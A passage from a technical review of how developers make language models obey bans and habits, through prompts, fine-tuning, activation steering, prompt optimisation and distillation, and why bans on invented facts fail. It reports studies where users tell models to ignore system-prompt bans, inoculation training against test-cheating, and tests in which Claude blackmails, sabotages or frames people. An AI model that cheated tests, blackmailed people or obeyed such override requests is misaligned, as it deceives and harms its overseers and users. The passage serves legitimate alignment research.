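In Llama-2-7B, the prompt halved familiarity, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. The larger Llama-2-13B did better with the prompt than the 7B model did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the prompt did better than every Llama model. Thaker and colleagues conclude that such simple methods can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning. However, only the first comparison uses the same model for both methods, and fine-tuning worked better there. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it tests prompts on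 GPT-4 and fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B.

The *Harry Potter* prompt also affected unrelated tests. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama-2-7B.

| Test | Original | After 120 steps of fine-tuning | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 74.4% | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 44.0% | 41.4% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
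| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 57.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |

Each HellaSwag question offers four endings, so guessing would score about 25%. A score below that suggests the prompt disrupted how the model handled the questions rather than removing its common sense.

The second test, TOFU, used a model trained on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The aim was to withhold everything about a list of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. A prompt made no difference to the model's answers. A filter worked much better. A second model read each answer, and if it found information about a listed author, the software replaced the answer with a refusal. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system refused 92% to 98% of the questions about listed authors and still answered more than 99% of the others correctly.

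With Llama-2-7B as the filter and 10 authors on the list, the system refused 99.5% of the questions it should have refused, but answered only 10% of the others. GPT-4 also had an advantage that a filter for real people would not have, because it had written the invented biographies.

Thaker and colleagues assumed that users would ask ordinary questions and not try to get around the restriction. They measured only the model's answers, not what remained in the weights. Even fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because other researchers got the fine-tuned *Harry Potter* model to reveal information about the books.

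### Adding a concept and suppressing one

Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The simplest method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the residual stream at one layer, which pushes the text toward or away from a concept. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the developer needs access to the model's internals.

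*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on four sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The task was to work a concept into answers to unrelated requests. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the fine-tuning methods trained on 72 example answers. Another language model scored each new answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the request and on fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

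The table shows average results for each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion. LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the frozen weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn changes to the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder finds possible concepts inside the model without labeled examples.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
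|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompt had almost no advantage over the best trained methods on the small model but was clearly ahead on the larger one, probably because the larger model followed instructions better. The overall averages in *AxBench*, 0.894 for prompting and 0.676 for full fine-tuning, exaggerate the difference because the fine-tuning average comes only from the small model and just 20 concepts. More training examples might also have helped fine-tuning.

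A ban requires a model to suppress a concept rather than add one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested suppression on models with up to 27 billion weights. They rewrote users' requests to invite a concept, then compared a system prompt that banned it with a trained steering vector that pushed the model away from it. In a second test, users told the model to disregard its system prompt. This test used 20 rules about form and content instead of the original concepts, so scores are comparable only within a row. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 2.

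| Test | Gemma 3 12B: prompt | Gemma 3 12B: vector | Gemma 3 27B: prompt | Gemma 3 27B: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that invite the concept | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Users tell the model to ignore the ban | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The prompt worked better in the first test, and the vector worked better in the second. A user's message can compete with a written ban, but it can't switch off a vector that the software adds at every step. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompts held up worse in larger models. They suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following a user's instruction to ignore other instructions. Models trained since then to rank the system prompt above the user may resist such requests better.

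The suppression tests did not include LoRA or full fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a ban trained into the weights would hold up as well as the vector did.

Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labeled data to choose better features from sparse autoencoders and came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better. They note that the comparison favors prompts because the models had been trained to follow them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the model's internal numbers strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this, and it compared favorably with prompting on the same benchmark. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that prompting worked about equally well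 for broad and detailed instructions, while steering matched it only for the broadest.

### Optimised prompts and reinforcement learning

A fair comparison should refine the prompt as much as the weights. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a program that improves the prompt by trial and error. It runs a prompt on a few examples and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning and any error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which the program keeps if it scores better on those examples. The program picks the next prompt to revise from all those that score best on at least one example, so it does not keep refining a single idea.

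They compared this with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model. GRPO had 24,000 trials for each task. In each trial, the model made one attempt and the software scored it.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | Optimised prompt | Trials for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
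| PUPA (using an outside model without exposing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

The optimised prompts scored about six points higher than GRPO on average. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from a score, while GEPA also learns from a written account of what went wrong. The starting prompts were also very short, and one named only the input and output fields, so part of the gain may come from explaining the task properly. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, where its six-point lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems.

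The prompt gained less than two points on IFBench and 11 on PUPA, the two tasks most like a ban. The difference may be partly because an instruction to withhold private details can be spelled out more fully than a ban on a single word.

Longer training can reverse the result. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, write in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) that prompt optimisation alone usually cannot match the gains from changing the weights. They ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps or until it stopped improving, and compared it with a method that alternates between prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning. In each cycle, GEPA produces several prompts, and the model then trains for six steps while using them.

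The team fitted curves to the scores to estimate the level each method would eventually reach. The estimates for the combination and for reinforcement learning alone were 47.4% and 43.0% for predicting the output of computer code, 49.2% and 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% and 17.3% for a hard version of HoVer. The combination also needed 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps to reach the best score of reinforcement learning alone.

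Because the prompts contained some of the task-specific information, the weights had to change less. At the same score, the combined method's output probabilities differed from the original model's by up to 70% less, measured by KL divergence. This suggests that developers who want to suppress a phrase could keep the ban in the prompt during training instead of relying on the weights alone, but Tiwari and colleagues did not test bans.

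### Training the prompt's effect into the weights

A developer who has found a good prompt can train the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, do this by minimising

KL(P₀(· | u) ‖ P(·))

where P₀(· | u) is the original model's distribution over texts when it has the prompt u, and P(·) is the new model's distribution without it. They sample answers from the prompted model and train a LoRA adapter until the unprompted model gives similar probabilities to each next token. This often took as little as five minutes. The resulting models performed within 8% of the prompted originals on instructions such as "always be sad". Giving a trained model the same prompt again often strengthened the effect.

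In this method, the new model learns from texts that the prompted model wrote. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead let the new model write its own answers without the prompt, then use the prompted model's probabilities to correct each token. The new model therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes. The table shows accuracy on medical questions and on a safety task that involves recognising hateful or abusive text.

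| Model | Medical: no prompt | Medical: prompt | Medical: trained in | Safety: no prompt | Safety: prompt | Safety: trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

The trained models beat the prompted models they had learned from. Some of the gain may come from training on questions from the same datasets as the test, so a new system prompt might not transfer as well to unfamiliar requests.

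Neither study trained a model to follow a ban on a phrase or subject. The method copies whatever the prompted model does, including its failures. If a model says a forbidden word in 40% of its answers despite the ban, a perfect copy will also say it in 40%. The copy would also give the shorter, vaguer answers that some bans cause. Zhang and colleagues' Targeted Negative Training avoids copying the forbidden words by setting the probability of marked tokens to zero in the training target. A developer could also filter the prompted model's answers and fine-tune on the ones that obeyed the ban. Thaker and colleagues suggest using a prompt to hide information until fine-tuning is possible, and using the prompted answers as training examples.

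### Choosing between them in practice

A prompt takes little work to write, but the model has to process it with every request. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason to move long system prompts into the weights. The time needed up front for training varies greatly. Castricato and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to produce their data, on top of 20,000 to 30,000 hours of prototyping, whereas Bhargava and colleagues needed minutes. Most of the difference comes from the data. Castricato and colleagues built a large dataset to teach a model to obey any ban, while Bhargava and colleagues used a single prompt to generate the examples.

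Prompts are also faster to change. Once Castricato and colleagues had trained their models, they could forbid a new subject by adding a line to the system prompt, without another training run. Prompts can also be reused on a different model when a provider retires the old one, whereas fine-tuned weights can't. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and then used them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. With prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself, the score reached 65.2.

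A LoRA adapter is nearly as easy to remove as a line in a prompt, if the developer has kept it separate from the original weights. Bhargava and colleagues could also weaken the prompt's trained-in effect by stopping training early. Correcting a model with more training is less dependable. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then on HoVer, its HoVer score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The model from the combined method learned the new task almost as well as one with no earlier training.

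A prompt at the beginning of a long conversation gradually loses influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measures this by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text and comparing its internal numbers. The difference shrinks roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the text's length reduces it by about the same factor. Beyond the first layer, it shrinks faster in trained models than in models with random weights. A small internal difference might still be enough to make the model obey a ban. But earlier researchers found that a personality set by a system prompt drifts within a few turns, and Bhargava and colleagues report that training the prompt into the weights reduces this drift.

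Another option is to repeat the ban after the user's latest message. In one of Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained a long series of example answers that broke the rules. Adding the ban at the end worked about as well as the steering vector and much better than stating it only at the start. However, repeating the ban also made the model more likely to reveal the system prompt. When users told the model to ignore the ban, it worked less well at the end than at the start.

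Either method can harm other abilities. When Bhargava and colleagues tested their trained models on unrelated benchmarks, accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. Prompts optimised for one task usually have little effect on others. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that, on average, they gained 7.1 points on the original task and lost 0.3 on the rest. Averages can hide severe failures, as the HellaSwag result shows. Agrawal and colleagues searched for a harmful prompt and found one that only added trivia, such as that honey never spoils, to the instructions for AIME problems. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

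## How far does a trained habit or ban spread beyond its target?

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training aimed at one kind of answer can change others. A habit that a developer rewards in one setting may appear everywhere. Training may also spread less than the developer intended, affecting only situations like those in the training data.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

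OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to overuse the word "goblin". After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. The check found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the release and "gremlin" 52% more often, which the company did not find especially alarming.

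The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set through a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI has published mention no creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

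A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain some of this difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". That figure measures the consistency of the bonus, not its size, but even a small bonus can add up because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many answers.

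OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. But it found that the creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, though they started out less common without it.

OpenAI believes that reusing the model's output then reinforced the habit. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often, and some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on those examples could make mentions of goblins more common even without a reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

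This explanation is convincing but not proven. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would test it directly. Anything else that made creature words more common under every prompt would also produce the parallel rise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that may allow better measurements by calculating how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's rise during reinforcement learning.

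### What the repairs could reach

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The retirement could only affect the two thirds of "goblin" mentions that came from Nerdy answers, because the model had written the other third without the Nerdy prompt and its weights had not changed.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. These changes could help only models trained afterward, and GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy answers from the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had started it.

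Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, so OpenAI resorted to a negative instruction, banning them in the developer prompt for Codex only. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI also published a short command that deletes every line mentioning them from the instructions and then starts Codex.

OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not cover whether the new reward and the filtered data fixed the problem in later models. Filtering alone may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and looked at three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

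The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model, which had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. One explanation Engels and Nanda consider is that some examples contain a form of the trait too mild for a filter to catch, so they remain after the obvious cases are deleted. New answers, unlike deletion, also show the model what to do instead.

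A word is much easier to filter out of training data than a style. The examples that pass the filter may still have the playful style that made goblins likely, and a model trained on them could start mentioning some other creature instead. If Engels and Nanda's result applies here, rewriting the affected answers would work better than discarding them.

### Feedback meant for one context

Someone who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss probably still wants them in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confines such feedback to the right context. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half of them written by GPT-4.

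One piece of feedback asked the model to answer Python coding questions with code alone. This feedback applies to "Write a basic Queue class in Python" but not to "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" Prompts that only resemble the target, such as a question about good C++ libraries, are the difficult cases. For each piece of feedback, GPT-4 wrote prompts where it applied and similar ones where it did not. The unrelated prompts came from an existing dataset.

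The researchers' remedy, which they call C3PO, trains on all three groups. Where the feedback applies, DPO trains the model to prefer answers revised to follow it, as in the Pink Elephant study. For the other prompts, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to keep giving its original answers:

L = L_DPO(relevant prompts) + λ₁ × L_SFT(unrelated prompts) + λ₂ × L_SFT(similar prompts)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behavior. In the table, the first score measures how much better the answers followed the feedback than the original model's did (the maximum is 1). The second measures how much the answers changed where the feedback did not apply (0 is best). GPT-4 judged most of the answers.

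| Method | Feedback followed where it applies | Change where it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the feedback still leaked into other answers. With DPO alone, the feedback leaked just as much, and the model followed it only half as well. Based on these averages, C3PO cut the leakage by about 70% compared with the prompt, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 30%.

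A 2026 model would probably be much better than this one at judging from the prompt alone where an instruction applies. The problem with DPO is less likely to disappear with better models, because its loss is computed only on prompts in the training set. Protecting the old behavior too strictly also weakens the new behavior. When Stephan and colleagues made the model match all of its original probabilities on the other prompts, instead of just training it on its original answers, it followed the feedback much less well where the feedback did apply.

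They also trained separate LoRA adapters for two pieces of feedback and added the weights together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces about as well as models trained on only one, with no extra leakage. A developer might therefore be able to train bans separately and combine them, though combining many bans could give different results from combining two.

Trained behavior does not always spread beyond its target. Castricato and colleagues' Pink Elephant training changed the answers only when the system prompt contained a ban. The forbidden subject varied from one conversation to the next, so the model had to learn to use the prompt. The Nerdy reward did not require this, because a model that mentioned goblins more often under every prompt scored just as well as one that did so only for Nerdy users.

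### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Some useful training data also teaches a bad habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, keep the answers in such data but change the prompts to ask explicitly for the habit. For example, if the solutions to programming problems work only on the test shown in the prompt, the researchers add an instruction to write code that passes that test and fails on everything else. After training, they use the model without the added instruction.

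Adding an instruction to cheat to the training prompt is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, rather than in general. The arithmetic of fine-tuning suggests why this might work. When the model trains on an example, the upward push on each token's logit is one minus the token's probability. If a cheating solution begins with a token that has a probability of 0.05 under the normal prompt, the push is 0.95. If the added instruction raises that probability to 0.7, the push is only 0.3, so there is less pressure on the weights to change.

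Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behavior before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions at all, so they could not make the comparison.

They tried the method on four kinds of unwanted behavior:

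- **Cheating on tests.** They trained Qwen 2 7B on nothing but cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model then solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well.
- **A misleading pattern.** In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. An instruction to rate such reviews higher stopped Llama 3 8B from relying on this pattern most of the time, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.
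- **Agreeing with mistakes.** Gemma 2B learned from conversations in which the user's solution to a mathematics problem was always right. Most prompts that asserted the user was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later.
- **Abusive replies.** The researchers trained Qwen 2 7B on persuasive but toxic Reddit comments. Four of five inoculation prompts made its replies less abusive than training normally and adding a safety instruction afterward.

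The wording of the added instruction can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but most of them did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. More generally, penalising a model's wording can change that wording without changing the model's behavior.

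This method requires the developer to know about the bad habit before training. In preliminary experiments on cheating and abusive replies, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the same idea independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, show that the model still learns the unwanted trait. A model fine-tuned on insecure code is known to start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented this under ordinary prompts, but the malicious answers came back easily when the system prompt was "You are evil". They also returned to some extent with "You write insecure code", and even with "You write secure code".

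*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a method meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring a trait back. The method adds a single inoculation prompt, and only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, irrelevant statements, requests for the opposite behavior and direct bans on the trait, so the model sees good behavior under many different prompts.

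The Nerdy system prompt was a little like an accidental inoculation, because it asked for playful language during the training that rewarded mentions of goblins, but the habit spread anyway. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for playfulness in general, and in the restaurant experiment vague instructions worked worse than specific ones. Wichers and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the goblin habit came from reinforcement learning.

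### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers also have trouble getting good behavior to spread far enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training frequently carries over poorly to new situations. Anthropic's work on Claude's character has often changed the model's behavior in only a narrow range of contexts. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

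Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of making such training spread. Their main test puts Claude in fictional situations where it can act on its own and could achieve its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

The team first tried to fix this by training on similar cases. They had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new answers with an extra system prompt that described a careful, honest and law-abiding assistant, and removed that prompt before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the second.

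| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Differences in the number of examples do not explain these results, which were similar when the team cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

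The advice in the last row looks quite unlike the test. A user describes a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant talks it through but faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Training on this advice still gave the same result as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best score for overall misbehavior on a broader automated assessment.

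Training on cases close to the test can make a model seem safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A developer who checks a ban only on prompts like those used in training could likewise overestimate how well the ban works on other prompts.

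The subject of the advice was not enough by itself. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating the behavior. The rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

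In one variation, they reversed inoculation by putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers, and this reduced misbehavior further. By the same arithmetic as before, training pushes the model harder toward the good answer when the instruction makes that answer less likely.

Seemingly irrelevant details also affected how far the training reached. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to a character called Claude. Most of that training used ordinary chats, without the software tools available in the test. When the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chats, the model's test results improved faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

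Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This evidence all comes from Anthropic's own models and concerns ethical conduct. There is less reasoning to teach behind a ban on a stock phrase, but a developer could still train on answers that explain why a metaphor would distract the reader.

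The form of the training text also mattered. When the researchers turned the documents about the constitution into questions and answers, the models learned the facts less well and made up more. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model trained on an assistant's confident answers about something it doesn't know may learn that the assistant makes things up on that subject.

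## Why can a rule against inventing facts about people not be written as a list of phrases?

A text search cannot enforce a rule against inventing facts about people, because the same sentence can be true of one person and false of another. To follow such a rule, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has learned a fact, and it has to decline to answer when that signal is weak.

### The same words can be true or false

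Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences containing the phrase "was convicted of fraud", of which 900 are true and 100 are false. It also makes 400 false accusations in other words, such as "served two years for swindling investors". A penalty strong enough to eliminate the phrase would remove the 900 true sentences along with the 100 false ones, and would leave 400 of the 500 false accusations in place.

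Adding "swindling investors" to the list would catch some of those 400, but it would also remove every true sentence with the same words, and a model can always word the accusation differently. The list would even remove corrections such as "It is untrue that he was convicted of fraud". A developer could instead list whole sentences with names in them, which would make the list a database of facts. It would separate true claims from false ones only for people whose records someone had already checked, and an entry would go out of date whenever a court overturned a conviction.

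Many invented facts contain no suspicious words. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and all of them were wrong. They also asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" in three attempts, but his birthday is in autumn. A list of banned phrases can't rule out these dates, because each is the correct answer for other people.

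Penalising one wrong answer mostly leads to another. If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability and training eliminates one wrong date, the chance of a wrong answer falls from 364/365 to 363/364, a drop of less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The freed probability goes mostly to the other dates, just as a penalty on one stock phrase makes others more likely. Very little goes to "I don't know" unless the model already gave that answer a substantial probability.

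### What negative examples would have to teach

A defender of training can reply that models generalise, so negative examples don't have to work like a list. For example, training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its behavior in quite different situations. Thousands of invented facts marked as bad might therefore teach a model to stop inventing facts, however it words them.

A list of phrases could work only if invented facts shared something that the model can detect and that true statements lack. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing spelling mistakes with false birthdays. After enough examples like "Greetings" (valid) and "Greatings" (error), a model can recognise spelling mistakes it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" (valid) and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" (error) contain no such pattern,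 so learning that the second date is wrong does not help the model judge anyone else's birthday.

A phrase ban resembles the spelling case because the forbidden feature is in the text. When the ban is on invented facts, the model might instead learn some other feature that the bad examples happen to share. If most of them accuse people of crimes, it might avoid mentioning crime at all, including well-documented convictions. If most of them concern obscure people, it might refuse to discuss anyone obscure.

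To generalize correctly from the bad examples, the model would have to connect them with its own lack of knowledge. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can reliably produce it from its weights or from the documents in its prompt. Whether a claim should be labeled good or bad therefore depends on what the model knows as well as on whether the claim is true. If a model guesses which of two universities someone attended, half of its guesses may be right. Labels based only on truth would mark those guesses as good and train the model to keep guessing.

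The amount of correct information models can give about a person varies greatly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models on 4,685 people and things, without web search. Each prompt gave a name and a short description and allowed the answer "unknown". A judge model counted the person as recognised only if the answer contained a specific correct fact that the description did not reveal.

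| Group or person | Share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Invented people | 2% or less |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 100% |

About four of the 36 models had knowledge of a typical medallist, so a correct biographical detail from any of the others would be a lucky guess. Examples labelled for one model could therefore be wrong for another. Still, the person accounted for 56% of the variation in the verdicts and the model for 9%, so models tend to lack knowledge of the same people. Asking a model whether it knows someone is unreliable, because Li and Shi found that the answer reflects a general expectation about who appears in training text, not what the model itself can recall.

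### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, was published in *Nature* in 2026 and is a revised version of their 2025 preprint.

They start with a set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. They then define a test in which half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal probability. Any language model can take this test. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's answer is "valid" for every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and "error" for the rest. The theorem connects the model's score with the errors it makes when it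 writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The proof covers texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore writes these errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies them.

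Below the threshold, the only misclassified texts are valid ones to which the model gives too little probability. Valid texts make up half the test, so doubling this misclassification rate gives the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. A well-calibrated model puts the same total probability there. At most |V| valid texts lie below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest.

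For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, and that "I don't know" is not an option for now. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%.

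A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly calibrated. It always gives an answer that the training text gives only some of the time, which makes δ large enough to cancel the bound.

### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how often a model will face questions like this. It uses the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one for each of two other people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

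The model may still get those two birthdays right if it has memorised them. The rate matters because, by a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the examples are singletons, about 20% of future questions will probably be about people whose birthdays are not in the data.

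For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

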